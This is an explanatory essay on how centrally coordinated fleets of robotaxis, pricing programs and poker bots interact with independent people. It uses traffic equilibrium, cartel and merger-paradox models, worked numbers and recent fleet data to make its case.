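# Centrally coordinated AI fleets and the independent people who share roads, markets and services with them

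## What is a centrally coordinated fleet, and how does it differ from many separate machines?

A centrally coordinated fleet is a group of cars, trading programs, chat agents or other agents whose decisions a single firm or person controls. The people who share a road, a market or a service with the fleet mostly each decide for themselves. In a small traffic model, a thousand commuters cross a river every morning by one of two routes. Route A is short but fills up quickly, and route B is longer but has more room. Each driver chooses from experience. Then one company takes over a hundred of the cars and decides every morning how many of them take each route. The other nine hundred drivers keep choosing for themselves.

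Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2024) simulated this situation in *Social impact of CAVs* (connected and autonomous vehicles). The case is useful because the company's cars differ from human-driven ones only in how their routes are chosen. They drive the same way and follow no closer behind the car in front. Human drivers know only the trips they have made themselves. After each trip, they update their estimated travel time for the route they took, giving the latest trip a weight of 20%, and leave their estimate for the other route unchanged. The company knows the travel times on both routes and predicts perfectly how many humans will take each one that day.

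The hundred cars are a *fleet*, meaning many agents that share one *policy*, the rule that turns what an agent observes into what it does. The *operator* is the firm or person who sets the fleet's objective and policy. The nine hundred other drivers are *independents*, who share the environment with the fleet but decide for themselves, each with their own policy. The *fleet share* is the fraction of all participants that the operator controls, here 10%.

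Vehicles form a fleet when they are centrally coordinated, whether or not they are automated. If a hundred commuters each bought a self-driving car, and each car looked for its owner's quickest way to work, the cars would not be a fleet. Human drivers, however, can form one. Jamróz and colleagues point out that their fleet could equally represent people who subscribe to a common route guidance service.

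An operator also has a single objective to set, and the behaviour of the whole fleet follows from it. In the simulation the operator picks the split between A and B that minimises a weighted sum:

w₁ × (total travel time of the fleet) + w₂ × (total travel time of the independents)

A fleet with a weight of 1 on its own travel time and 0 on human drivers' time is selfish. With weights of 0 and 1 it is altruistic, and with 1 and 1 it serves everyone on the road equally. Jamróz and colleagues also tested a malicious fleet (0 and −1), which is set to slow human drivers down, and a disruptive one (1 and −9), which does the same while also limiting its own travel time. Only the weights differ between the five versions; the cars, roads and information are identical. Making the same change across a hundred separately owned machines would require persuading a hundred owners.

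### One operator, one vendor, or nobody

People often use "coordinated algorithms" for three quite different arrangements.

The simplest case is one operator that commands its own agents. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is an example. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form that Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator on 2 July 2026, covers 3,871 robotaxis that run the same generation of driving system. Waymo owns all of them, so the form's entries for dealer and owner notification dates read "No Dealers" and "No Owners". Waymo changed how thousands of these cars behave in thirteen days. It began to install new software on 16 June, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had it.

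Rival firms that follow one vendor's software fall between a fleet and a set of separate machines. *Shared pricing software* is a program from one vendor that recommends or sets prices for firms that should compete with each other. The best-known vendor is RealPage, whose product recommends rents to landlords. Each landlord still owns its buildings, keeps its own profit and can usually overrule a recommendation. The less often firms overrule the software, the more they resemble a fleet. If they all accept every price, the vendor is effectively their operator, while if they mostly ignore the prices, it is only giving advice. A navigation app is a similar case, because its users can ignore its directions.

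The remaining arrangement has no common operator or vendor. Two sellers each run their own program, which learns from that seller's profits. The programs do not communicate, but they might still arrive at high prices if each learns that the other will soon match a price cut. Economists call prices above the level that competing sellers would reach *supracompetitive*, and they call holding prices there without any agreement or communication *tacit collusion*. Strictly speaking, these programs are independent machines and not a fleet.

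A centrally run fleet, the clients of one pricing vendor, and separate programs that have learned to act in step can look the same to a customer, who sees only prices that move together. They differ in who could change the behaviour of all the agents with one decision. Waymo can do this for its fleet. A pricing vendor can change what it recommends, but its clients then have to go along. Nobody can do it for the separate programs, which learned to act in step without anyone deciding that they should.

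### Coordination and correlated failure

The agents of a fleet can also act alike through *correlated failure*, in which the same fault appears in many agents at once because they run the same software. For example, Waymo's July form described a fault involving freeway construction zones, and the company entered 100% under "estimated percentage with defect".

A fleet's mistakes differ from ordinary human error because they can all happen together. If a thousand drivers each pass one road sign a day, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misreading it, about one will get it wrong on a typical day, and more than five will do so less than once in a thousand days. A thousand cars with one policy might instead all pass the same sign on a given day. If one sign in a thousand confuses the policy, years may go by without a mistake before all thousand cars misread a sign on the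 same day. The average is one mistake a day in both cases, but police, road crews and other drivers have to deal with the fleet's mistakes all at once. Repairs to the fleet also come all at once, as the thirteen days in June show, whereas each human driver has to learn the lesson separately.

Real fleets are less uniform than this. The July form left out vehicles that could not drive on freeways without a driver, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes a fleet that runs two generations of the driving system side by side. Correlated failure can also spread beyond a single operator, because rivals that license the same program share its faults.

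Deliberate coordination follows from the operator's objective, whereas a correlated failure usually serves nobody, including the operator. The distinction is not always clear. If an operator knows about a fault and chooses not to fix it because the repair costs too much, it seems fair to treat the behaviour as policy from then on.

### Equilibrium, externality and commitment

The two routes are also enough to explain the few ideas from economics and game theory that the subject needs. Jamróz and colleagues use a standard formula for travel time:

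time = time on an empty road × (1 + (cars ÷ capacity)²)

Route A takes 5 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 500 cars. Route B takes 15 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 800. Suppose all thousand drivers are independents who care only about time. Under the formula, the two routes take equally long, about 16.4 minutes, when about 755 cars use A and 245 use B. No driver can then save time by switching routes. A situation in which no participant can gain by changing only their own choice is a *Nash equilibrium*. The traffic version is the *user equilibrium*, which goes back to the transport researcher John Wardrop. The humans in the simulation have personal route preferences and sometimes pick at random, so their traffic does not settle at exactly this point.

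No driver has a reason to switch roads at this equilibrium, but together they spend more time travelling than they need to. Each car on A adds a little under two seconds to the trip of each of the roughly 750 others there, or almost 23 minutes in total. A car on B adds less than 3 minutes in total to other drivers' trips. If one driver moved from A to B, the others would save about 20 minutes between them, while that driver would lose perhaps a second and get nothing in return. A harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who makes the decision is an *externality*.

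The *system optimum* is the traffic pattern with the lowest total travel time for everyone. Here it puts about 597 cars on A and 403 on B, and the average trip falls from 16.4 to 14.8 minutes. But the trip by A now takes about 12 minutes and the trip by B almost 19, so everyone on B would like to switch. Because independents are free to switch, they do not stay at the optimum when left alone.

When the company takes over its hundred cars, the number of players in the game falls from 1,000 to 901, and one of them can move a hundred cars at once. The company also bears part of the externality, because some of the delay each of its cars causes affects its other ninety-nine. If it is selfish, it still ignores the delay it causes the nine hundred cars it doesn't control.

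The last idea is *commitment*, which means fixing one's behaviour first, so that others must adapt to it. Game theorists call the party that commits first a *Stackelberg leader*, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. Suppose that two cars meet in a street too narrow for both, and one has to back up. A human driver who refuses may be bluffing. If an operator programs every car in its fleet never to back up and keeps that policy in place, local drivers will learn this within a few weeks and start to back up themselves, without the operator having to threaten anyone.

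Commitment does not always help the operator. If the company with the hundred cars sent them all down A every morning, and the nine hundred other drivers cared only about time, some of those drivers would switch to B until A was back to 755 cars, and the company would have gained nothing. In the simulation, the operator instead predicts each day what the humans will do and then chooses its best reply. This is one of the reasons Jamróz and colleagues contrast their set-up with the usual Stackelberg models. An operator may therefore benefit from moving first or from knowing what others are about to do, and these two advantages are easy to confuse.

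### Rivals, customers and bystanders

"Harm" can mean different things depending on who suffers it. *Rivals* compete with the operator. If a robotaxi company wins passengers from a taxi firm by offering cheaper rides, the taxi firm loses money, but that is how competition is supposed to work, and few people would want to prevent it. Harm to rivals is a concern mainly when the operator wins by means other than a better offer, or when it can raise prices once the rivals have gone.

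*Customers* deal with the operator directly. They may pay too much, or a chat agent may refuse them a refund they are owed. They can in principle leave, but leaving helps little if every other seller uses the same software.

*Bystanders* have no dealings with the operator. The nine hundred commuters are bystanders, yet their trip to work depends on where the company sends its cars. Externalities fall mostly on people like them, who have no contract to complain about and no account to close. The groups overlap. The same person can be a customer when riding in a robotaxi on Friday night and a bystander when stuck behind one on Monday morning.

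Jamróz and colleagues distinguish two comparisons that are easily confused. The first compares the travel times of the remaining human drivers with those of the fleet's cars in the same period. The second compares them with human drivers' travel times before the fleet arrived. Only the second shows whether the fleet has made human drivers worse off. They could be slower than the fleet's cars but faster than they used to be, in which case their complaint would be about fairness. Whether such a complaint justifies a rule is a harder question that travel times can't settle.

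### How large the fleets are

Robotaxis are the easiest fleets to count. Sherwood News, a business news site, put Waymo's fleet at more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025. In *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, DiMauro (2026) reported 4,000 vehicles on 19 October 2026 and a plan to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027. The latest count is 4,488, which Rivers took on 30 November from recall documents that seem to cover the company's entire self-driving fleet. The July form's figure of 3,871 is not directly comparable because it leaves out part of the fleet.

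Waymo says little about where its cars are. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reports estimates that Bloomberg compiled around 1 September: more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix, with only dozens in some of the newer cities. The San Francisco service area covers more than 860 square kilometres, so it has between one and two Waymo cars per square kilometre. Los Angeles has about three. The cars are a small share of all traffic, far below the one in ten in the commuting example, although their share on a particular street late at night can be much larger than their share across the whole city.

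A Waymo spokesperson said on 17 November 2026 that the company provides "over half a million trips each week", according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company. That is twice the 250,000 of April 2025, but the official figure has hardly changed since Waymo announced 500,000 in March. The best numbers come from California, where operators must report to the state's utilities commission. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 51,000 a day. In China, the search company Baidu runs a comparable service, Apollo Go. It had reached 30 cities by October and drove about 34 million kilometres autonomously in the third quarter, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), which is based on the company's results.

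Trading programs and customer-service agents are much harder to count, partly because it is unclear what to count. A robotaxi has a number plate and can be in only one place, but a trading firm can run one program through many accounts, or many programs through one, and can start or stop a copy in seconds. The firm's share of orders or trading volume is therefore a better guide to its weight in the market than the number of programs it runs. In customer service, the natural unit is the conversation. A company may have one chat agent on its website or ten thousand, depending on whether one counts the software or the customers talking to it at that moment. The count makes no difference to a customer with a complaint, because the same policy applies in every conversation.

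## Where does an operator's advantage over independent people come from?

A company that controls a hundred cars can always let them behave as a hundred separate drivers would. Any advantage it has over those drivers must come from something they can't do separately. Taking control of more cars can still hurt the company, even though it always has the option of letting them act separately.

### Costs inside and outside the fleet

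Suppose that in the commuting example all hundred company cars start on the crowded route A. Moving one of them to B barely changes that car's travel time, since both routes take equally long, and it saves the other 99 just under two seconds each, or about three minutes in total. Unlike a driver acting alone, the company has a reason to count those three minutes.

Huang, in *Collusion in Atomic Splittable Routing Games*, gives the general rule for a coalition that acts as a single player. For each road it uses, the coalition compares

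travel time + (its own cars on the road × the delay that one more car causes each of them)

and moves cars until no other road has a lower total. For the company this means leaving about 65 cars on A and sending 35 to B. If nobody else changed route, its average trip would become half a minute shorter. The independents on A would save a minute each, and those on B would lose about 25 seconds, but the company counts neither effect. Its gain would also shrink as drivers on B noticed that A had become quicker, so the rule alone doesn't settle who ends up better off.

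Separate sellers can get the same benefit only if they collude or learn to hold back without an agreement. In a simple example, three firms sell the same good, the price is 1 minus the total amount they sell, and production costs nothing. Together they would earn the most by selling 1/2 in total, at a price of 1/2. If they split this equally, each sells 1/6 and earns 1/12. But if two of them keep to the agreement, the third can earn more by selling 1/3. The price then falls to 1/3, so the third firm earns 1/9 and the other two earn 1/18 each.

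Members of every cartel face this temptation, so they have to reach an agreement, watch one another and find some way to punish cheats, usually in secret. An operator that controls all three sellers can earn the cartel's profit without doing any of this, because raising one seller's output in the same way would cut its own combined profit from 1/4 to 2/9.

### Holding firm

Commitment works better for a fleet than for a person because all of a fleet's agents share its reputation. In the earlier example of a street too narrow for two cars, suppose backing up delays a driver by 20 seconds and a stand-off delays both drivers by a minute. A commuter who refuses to back up may teach the other driver to do so next time, but the two will probably never meet there again, so the commuter has wasted the minute.

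A fleet car that refuses also loses a minute, 40 seconds more than if it had backed up, but the other driver learns how every car in that fleet behaves. If this driver gives way from then on, the fleet saves 20 seconds at each later meeting, whichever of its cars is involved, and recovers its loss after two meetings. The operator can therefore gain from refusing without being tougher or more patient than the commuter, as long as it meets the same people often and is easy to recognise.

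### Shared plans and pooled information

Agents under one operator can share a plan made beforehand and can also share what they see along the way. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) illustrates the difference between the two with a pair of guessing games.

In one game, an adversary secretly chooses left or right, and two teammates win only if both make the same choice as the adversary. If each teammate tosses a separate coin, they win a quarter of the time. Always choosing left would not help, because the adversary would learn to choose right. But if they toss one coin before the game and both follow it, they win half the time. The gap grows with team size. Ten teammates with separate coins would win less than once in a thousand games, while ten who follow one coin would still win half.

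In the other game, one teammate sees the adversary's choice but can't act on it, and the other has to act without seeing it. A plan made beforehand still wins only half the time. If the first teammate can report what the adversary did, they always win. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) points out that teammates who can communicate enough to coordinate everything they do are in effect one player. An operator whose agents report to one computer is in that position from the start.

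Celli and Gatti designed these games to show how large the advantage can get. In games they generated at random, teams lost very little by being unable to communicate. Poker falls between these two cases. In *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies*, Farina, Celli and colleagues (2020) calculated how much two players could win from a third in small versions of poker. The pair could agree on a plan before the hand but could not signal during it, and the opponent made the best possible reply to the plan.

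In Kuhn poker, where each player gets one card and can bet one chip, the pair gained almost nothing and in some versions lost slightly. Leduc poker adds a shared card and a second round of betting. In that game, the pair could secure about 0.3 chips a hand in one version and between 0.84 and 0.97 in another, where each player pays one chip to enter the hand. Simple plans were enough for most of this gain. In the more profitable version, with the opponent acting first, the best single plan that Farina and colleagues computed earned 0.24 chips a hand, and choosing at random between two plans earned 0.70.

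### Experience and speed

Fleets also learn from far more encounters than any one person has. Suppose there are two ways to pull into a busy roundabout, and one works at the first attempt 70% of the time and the other 68%. To tell them apart with reasonable confidence, a driver would have to try each about 8,400 times. That would take 46 years for a commuter who passes once a day, but 17 days for a fleet whose cars enter the roundabout a thousand times a day, and the operator could then apply the result to every car. The difference of two percentage points hardly matters to the commuter, but it may be worth a lot to a company whose cars make the manoeuvre thousands of times.

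Separately owned cars could also pool their records if their owners agreed to share them, but an operator's cars do so by default.

Online poker is an example in which the independent people are the operator's opponents. Bot Farm Corporation, or BF Corp, grew out of a group of Siberian students of mathematics, physics and economics. They built software called "the brain" and ran it under many accounts, which let them play thousands of games a day instead of a few hundred, according to Bloomberg's *The Geniuses Who Invented the World's Best Poker Bots* (2024). The software drew on 3 terabytes of past games and could adjust its play to a particular opponent's record, according to Card Player's *New Report Details Major Siberian Poker Bot Operation*. Poker sites show only usernames, so someone who lost to one account might not know that the next account ran the same software and could already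 use the record of how they played.

An operator can also change its agents' behaviour faster than people can work out what has changed. By 2015, poker sites were using software to find bots. BF Corp hired programmers to give its bots believable mouse movements, chat messages and pauses of varying length. Each time a site added a defence, BF Corp's designers found a way around it, while the human players had to notice for themselves that the accounts they faced were behaving differently.

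Such individual learning can be slow. The simulated commuters of Jamróz and colleagues give their latest trip a 20% weight, so if a route suddenly becomes slower and stays that way, they need three trips on it to correct about half of their error and ten to correct about nine-tenths. If a company changed its policy every week, drivers' beliefs would always be out of date.

However, changing policy quickly can undermine an operator's commitments, so an operator that can rewrite its policy overnight has to persuade people that it won't. The fleet car in the narrow street gets its way because local drivers believe that it will never back up. If an update makes the cars more accommodating for a month, drivers will start to test them again, and the operator will have to go through more stand-offs to restore its reputation.

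### One operator, many names

Unlike the advantages described so far, some exist only because people are deceived into taking one participant for several. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, studied this in auctions where people can bid on any combination of several goods. In the standard design, the goods go to the bidders who value them most, and each winner pays the loss that its presence causes the others. If each person bids under only one name, honest bidding is everyone's best choice.

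Suppose an auction sells two goods and charges each winner the value that the other bidders lose because it took part. One bidder values the goods at 7 each, or 14 for both. A rival wants only the pair and values it at 12. The first bidder wins both goods and pays 12. Now suppose it opens a second account and bids 7 for one good from each account. Without one of the accounts, the rival would have won the pair, worth 12. When both take part, the other account wins a good worth 7. Each account therefore pays 12 − 7 = 5, and the bidder gets both goods for 10. The seller receives 2 less only because the bidder used two accounts.

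Better auction rules can't fully solve the problem of bidders using several names. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction can both make honest bidding under one name everyone's best choice and always give the goods to those who value them most.

1. If two different people each wanted one of the goods at 7, against the rival's 12 for the pair, each would pay at most about 5, because a bid just above 5 would also have won.
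2. A single bidder who valued the goods at 7 each would then have to get both for at most about 10, or it would do better under two names.
3. Someone who valued the goods at only 5.50 each could therefore claim to value them at 7, win both for about 10 and come out ahead. But the rival's 12 is more than this bidder's 11, so the rival should have won.

So honest bidding would not be everyone's best choice. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (2000), by the same researchers, describes an auction that resists false names by giving up some efficiency. Under the standard design, false names already bring no profit if the auction sells identical units and no bidder values an extra unit more than the one before. The trick above depends on a rival who wants both goods or neither.

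Yokoo and colleagues describe false-name bidding as a very restricted form of collusion, but easier to carry out, since a second email address costs almost nothing. The bidder also needs no partner who might cheat or reveal the scheme.

A poker player who holds several seats at one table also gains information. In Texas hold'em, players combine two private cards with cards that everyone can see. Suppose a player has two hearts and the first three shared cards include two more. One more heart would complete a flush, a strong hand. Nine of the 47 unseen cards are hearts, so the chance that the next card is a heart is 19%. If the same person secretly holds another seat with two more hearts, only seven of the 45 unseen cards are hearts, and the chance is below 16%. The other players have to bet without knowing this. The person with two seats can also play only the stronger hand, or raise from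 each seat in turn to drive out a player sitting between them.

Software for such teams has long been on sale. *The Rise of the PokerBots*, a post on the programming blog Coding Horror, describes a $200 package that combined a bot with a module that let several players share their cards. Under the rules of AGCO, the gaming regulator in Ontario, Canada, poker sites must prevent anyone from occupying more than one seat at a table, and no player may gain an advantage from seeing another player's cards.

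Having many accounts helps an operator even if they never play at the same table, because a site can't stop the whole operation by closing one of them. BF Corp's partners needed hundreds of real people to open "clean" accounts for the bots, with proof of identity where a site required it. These partners rented offices, hired staff and gave BF Corp a share of their winnings. Later BF Corp sold the software to anyone who wanted it, which made it closer to a vendor than a fleet operator.

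It is hard to estimate how common bot rings are because the only known cases are those somebody noticed. *WPT Global Poker Bot Controversy* (Brzozowski, 2025) reports that one player spent four months identifying more than 130 suspected bot accounts on a single site. According to Patrickson's *AI Poker Bots*, forum users flagged 2,587 accounts at another site, QQPK, in October 2026, and the site banned 724 of them in its first sweep. A suspected account may belong to a human, and neither report's figures show how many operators were involved.

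Bloomberg describes large numbers of people leaving poker sites as bots spread. Yet some private poker clubs invited bots in, because customers who log on and find empty tables don't stay. A club may therefore profit from bots that take its members' money.

### When acting together backfires

The company with a hundred cars can end up worse off than a hundred separate drivers would, even though it could always copy what they would do, because everyone outside the fleet responds to its behavior. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983) showed in *Losses From Horizontal Merger* that firms can lose money by merging, even if the merged firm runs its business without mistakes. Economists call this the merger paradox.

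In the earlier example, three sellers have no costs and the price is 1 minus total output. Without a cartel, each seller chooses its output at the same time as the others and correctly expects what they will do. In equilibrium, each sells 1/4 at a price of 1/4 and earns 1/16, so two of the sellers together earn 1/8.

Now these two merge. If the third seller kept selling 1/4, the merged pair would cut its output from 1/2 to 3/8. The price would rise to 3/8, and the pair would earn 9/64, slightly more than the 1/8 it earned before. The pair would gain because it now takes account of the harm the two used to do to each other. But the third seller responds to the higher price by selling more, which makes the pair cut back further, until the pair and the third seller each sell 1/3 at a price of 1/3. Each then earns 1/9, which is less than the pair earned before the merger but almost twice what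 the third seller earned.

The pair would prefer to keep selling 1/2, as its two members together did before. But if the outsider sold only 1/4, the pair would want to cut back to 3/8, and the outsider knows this. The pair can stop the outsider from expanding only if it fixes its own output first. If the pair commits to 1/2, the outsider's best reply is 1/4, and both sell the same amounts as before.

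| | Pair's output | Outsider's output | Price | Pair's profit | Outsider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate sellers | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Two merge, all choose at once | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Two merge, the pair commits first | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

The paradox also holds with more than three sellers. In *Losses from Merger* (1980), the working paper that preceded the article, Salant and colleagues show that a merger of two firms in this kind of market always loses money if at least one firm stays outside it. A larger merger also loses money unless it includes at least 80% of the firms, and adding members sometimes increases the loss. A small fleet share can therefore be worse for the operator than none if rivals are free to expand.

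This result depends partly on the model, in which sellers choose how much to sell. If they instead set prices for similar but not identical products, a rival would usually respond to a merger by raising its own price, which helps the merged firm. Operators that set prices are thus less exposed to the paradox than operators that decide how many cars or goods to send out. A merger may also save costs, although the saving can be too small to make up for the loss.

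Salant and colleagues also raise the objection to their own result that firms clever enough to merge may also anticipate how outsiders will respond. They note that a merged firm never loses from the merger if it commits first and takes that response into account. Where the merger would lose money if all firms chose at once, a firm that commits first in this way also sells more than it would in that case, and at a lower price.

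With four sellers, commitment pushes the price below its pre-merger level instead of only restoring it. Before any merger, the price is 1/5 and each seller earns 1/25. If two merge and everyone chooses at once, the price rises to 1/4 and each of the two outsiders' profits rises to 1/16. If the merged pair instead commits first to selling 1/2, the price falls to 1/6. The pair then earns 1/12, slightly more than the combined 2/25 it earned before merging, while each outsider's profit drops to 1/36.

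The same two sellers come under common control in both cases, yet rivals and customers are affected in opposite directions. A rival's complaint is therefore weak evidence that customers are worse off. Rivals' silence doesn't show that customers are unharmed either, because a competitor that profits from the higher price has good reason to keep quiet.

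## What does traffic theory predict when a fleet shares the road with individual drivers?

In the standard theory of road traffic, if a thousand commuters choose between two routes and a company takes over a hundred of their cars, nobody's travel time changes, including its own passengers'. The other nine hundred drivers adjust their routes in response until both routes take as long as before. The company starts to affect travel times when it controls about a third of the traffic, and on these two roads its own cars and the independent drivers then both save time on average. On other networks, a fleet can save itself time while increasing the total time people spend on the road.

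### The cost of separate choices

At the commuters' user equilibrium, 755 cars take A and 245 take B, and the average trip takes 16.4 minutes, compared with 14.8 at the system optimum. The *price of anarchy* is the total travel time at the user equilibrium divided by the total at the system optimum. Here it is 1.107, so drivers who choose separately spend about 11% more time travelling than they would under the best central plan.

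A planner finds the optimum by counting both each car's own travel time and the delay it causes others. At the user equilibrium, one more car on A adds 39.2 minutes to all drivers' combined travel time, while one more on B adds only 19.2, so the planner would move cars from A to B until an extra car added 26.4 minutes on either one.

The possible waste depends on how steeply travel times rise with traffic. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, gives limits that hold for any layout of roads. If travel time rises in a straight line with the number of cars, the price of anarchy never exceeds 4/3. If it rises with the square of that number, as in the commuting example, the limit is 3√3 ÷ (3√3 − 2), or about 1.63. There may also be no waste at all. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) shows that,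 for formulas of this type, even cars that try to reduce everyone's travel time cannot do so if all routes take equally long when empty. The commuting example has waste because A takes 5 minutes when empty and B takes 15.

### How the fleet chooses its routes

The fleet follows the rule given earlier for a coalition that acts as a single player. In symbols, suppose that *q* cars are on a route, that *f* of them belong to the fleet, and that the trip takes *t*(*q*) minutes. When the fleet adds a car, its total time on that route, *f* × *t*(*q*), grows by

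*t*(*q*) + *f* × *t*′(*q*)

where *t*′(*q*) is the delay that one more car causes each car on the route. The fleet moves cars until this sum is the same on every route it uses and no lower on any other.

In *On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency*, Toso, Parise and colleagues (2024) call this sum the marginal delay and use it in a game with two kinds of participant. Independents compare *t*(*q*) alone and take the quickest route, while the fleet compares marginal delays. Traffic is in equilibrium when no independent can find a quicker route and the fleet cannot reduce its total travel time.

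An independent driver compares routes by *t*(*q*), the travel time when *q* cars use the route. A planner minimizing everyone's total travel time would compare *t*(*q*) + *q* × *t*′(*q*), which adds the delay that one more car causes to all cars on the route. A fleet with *f* cars on the route compares *t*(*q*) + *f* × *t*′(*q*), which adds only the delay to its own cars. With only a few cars, the fleet ranks routes almost as an independent driver would. If it owned every car, *f* would equal *q* and it would choose the system optimum out of self-interest.

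### Why a small fleet has no effect

Independent drivers can undo a small fleet's improvement to traffic by changing routes in response, even though the company takes account of at least some of the delay its cars cause. Suppose the company's hundred cars all start on A and it moves 35 of them to B, as in the earlier calculation. A now takes 15.4 minutes and B takes 16.8. Independents on B can save time by switching to A, and once 35 of them have done so, both routes are back to 16.4 minutes.

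The company still has 65 cars on A, where one more car delays each of them by 1.8 seconds, and only 35 on B, where the delay is 0.7 seconds, so it moves more cars to B. Independents again take their places on A. The process ends with 28 of the company's cars on A and 72 on B. One more car on either route would then delay the rest of the fleet by about 50 seconds in total, so the company has nothing left to gain by moving cars. Both roads carry as much traffic as they did before the company existed.

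Independents can cancel the company's moves only while some of them are still on B. The company splits a larger fleet in the same proportions, with about 72% of its cars on B, and each of those cars replaces one independent there. When the fleet reaches 338 cars, 245 of them are on B and no independents remain there. If the company then moves another car from A to B, no independent can switch from B to A to cancel the move. The critical fleet share on these roads is therefore about 34%.

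The company cannot overcome this threshold by committing its cars to fixed routes. With 300 cars, it could send 260 to B and keep them there whatever happened, and the independents could not undo that. But the fleet's average trip would become about six seconds longer, while each independent would save 27 seconds.

### What happens above the threshold

Beyond 34%, all independent drivers are on A, and the fleet alone determines how many cars use B. The table gives the resulting travel times in minutes.

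| Fleet share | Cars on A | Independents' trip | Fleet's average trip | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 34% | 755 | 16.41 | 16.41 | 16.41 |
| 50% | 709 | 15.05 | 16.18 | 15.61 |
| 75% | 648 | 13.40 | 15.51 | 14.98 |
| 90% | 617 | 12.60 | 15.09 | 14.84 |
| 100% | 597 | – | 14.82 | 14.82 |

A fleet with half of all cars puts 209 on A and 291 on B. Each independent saves 81 seconds compared with the user equilibrium, and the average fleet car saves 14. This resembles the merger paradox, in which the firm outside the merger gains because the merged pair produces less. Here the fleet keeps some of its cars off A, and the independents benefit from the lighter traffic there.

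Anyone who rides in the fleet would get to work sooner by leaving it, so it is less obvious how a fleet would grow to this size. Battifarano and Qian (2023) argue in *The Impact of Optimized Fleets in Transportation Networks* that people accept slower routes in return for other benefits. A passenger can do something useful during the ride, and a driver who follows a navigation app does not have to remember the way. Battifarano and Qian add that users would find it very hard to check whether their route was the best one.

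At a fleet share of 90%, the average trip comes within two seconds of the optimum but does not reach it. Battifarano and Qian prove that when separate roads connect the same two places, a selfish fleet must control all the traffic to produce the optimum, unless the user equilibrium is already optimal.

The operator's objective makes a large difference. An operator trying to minimise everyone's travel time would send all its cars to B. The fleet would start to change traffic at 245 cars, once it had replaced every independent driver on B, and traffic would reach the optimum at 403. The fleet's passengers would then have trips of 18.8 minutes, while the 597 independents on A would need only 12.1. A private company has little reason to give its own passengers slower trips so that other drivers can have faster ones. The 40% share at which a fleet run for everyone's benefit could remove all the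 waste is therefore a poor guide to what a commercial fleet would do.

### The critical-share theorem

Other networks can also have such a threshold. Toso and colleagues study networks in which everyone has the same origin and destination. They prove that if the fleet uses only routes that independents also use at some fleet share, then at that share and every smaller one, the number of cars on each road is the same as if there were no fleet. In one of their examples, with three parallel roads, the threshold is about 25%.

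The proof turns fleet cars back into independent ones. Suppose a fleet has 30% of the traffic and meets the condition. If it hands a third of its cars on each route to individual owners, who at first keep to the same routes, its share falls to 20%.

1. The number of cars on each road has not changed, so neither have the travel times.
2. The new independents are on routes that other independents were already using. Those routes were the quickest available and still are, so the new independents have no reason to switch.
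3. The fleet has two-thirds as many cars on each route as before. Its new marginal delay is therefore one-third of the plain travel time plus two-thirds of the old marginal delay. The fleet's routes had the lowest value of both, so they also have the lowest value of the mixture, and the fleet has no reason to switch either.

The new situation is therefore an equilibrium for a fleet with a 20% share, and it is the one that will occur because the model has only one equilibrium traffic pattern. The same argument works for any other fraction of the fleet, down to a fleet of no cars, which is the ordinary user equilibrium.

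Toso and colleagues note that it can be difficult in practice to check whether a fleet uses only routes that independents use. Their theorem also requires a mathematical condition that rules out a second equilibrium. Travel-time formulas with powers up to the third can satisfy this condition, but Yi and Wei point out that engineers commonly use the fourth power. The result may well hold for steeper formulas, but this proof does not show that it does.

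A stronger result holds for parallel roads, which connect the same two places and share no stretch of road. Toso and colleagues show that if each extra car on a road also adds at least as much to its travel time as the one before, a growing fleet never increases total travel time and never slows independent drivers down. Their calculations showed the same pattern in a network with seven roads and four overlapping routes, but they have not proved it for such networks in general.

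### How a fleet can make traffic worse

These results assume that everyone is making the same trip. Battifarano and Qian give a counterexample with three groups of travellers. Their units are abstract, but are treated here as minutes and thousands of cars. A trip on the first road takes 50 minutes plus 1 minute for every thousand cars, while a trip on the second takes 10 minutes for every thousand cars. The first road has 13,000 drivers who cannot use the other, the second has 2,750 such drivers, and another 1,000 drivers can use either.

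Without a fleet, all 1,000 drivers who have a choice take the second road, where the trip lasts 37.5 minutes instead of 63. This is also the best pattern for everyone as a group, so the price of anarchy is 1 and a fleet has no waste to remove.

Now a company takes over 3,800 cars, about 23% of the total. They are all 2,750 cars that must use the second road, 1,000 of the 13,000 that must use the first, and 50 of the 1,000 that can use either. The company can choose a route only for those 50. If it moves them to the first road, their trips take 25.6 minutes longer, but the second road becomes half a minute quicker for the 2,750 fleet cars there.

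| | Cars | Change per car (minutes) | Total change (car-minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet cars that switch roads | 50 | +25.55 | +1,277.5 |
| Other fleet cars, second road | 2,750 | −0.50 | −1,375 |
| Other fleet cars, first road | 1,000 | +0.05 | +50 |
| Independents, second road | 950 | −0.50 | −475 |
| Independents, first road | 12,000 | +0.05 | +600 |

The fleet saves 47.5 car-minutes and the independent drivers lose 125, so total travel time rises by 77.5 car-minutes. The decision still benefits the company because it owns most of the cars on the second road, while almost all of those on the first belong to other people.

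The independent drivers cannot cancel the move as they did on the commuting roads, because some of them would have to switch from the first road to the second. The 950 who have a choice are already on the second, and the other 12,000 have no alternative.

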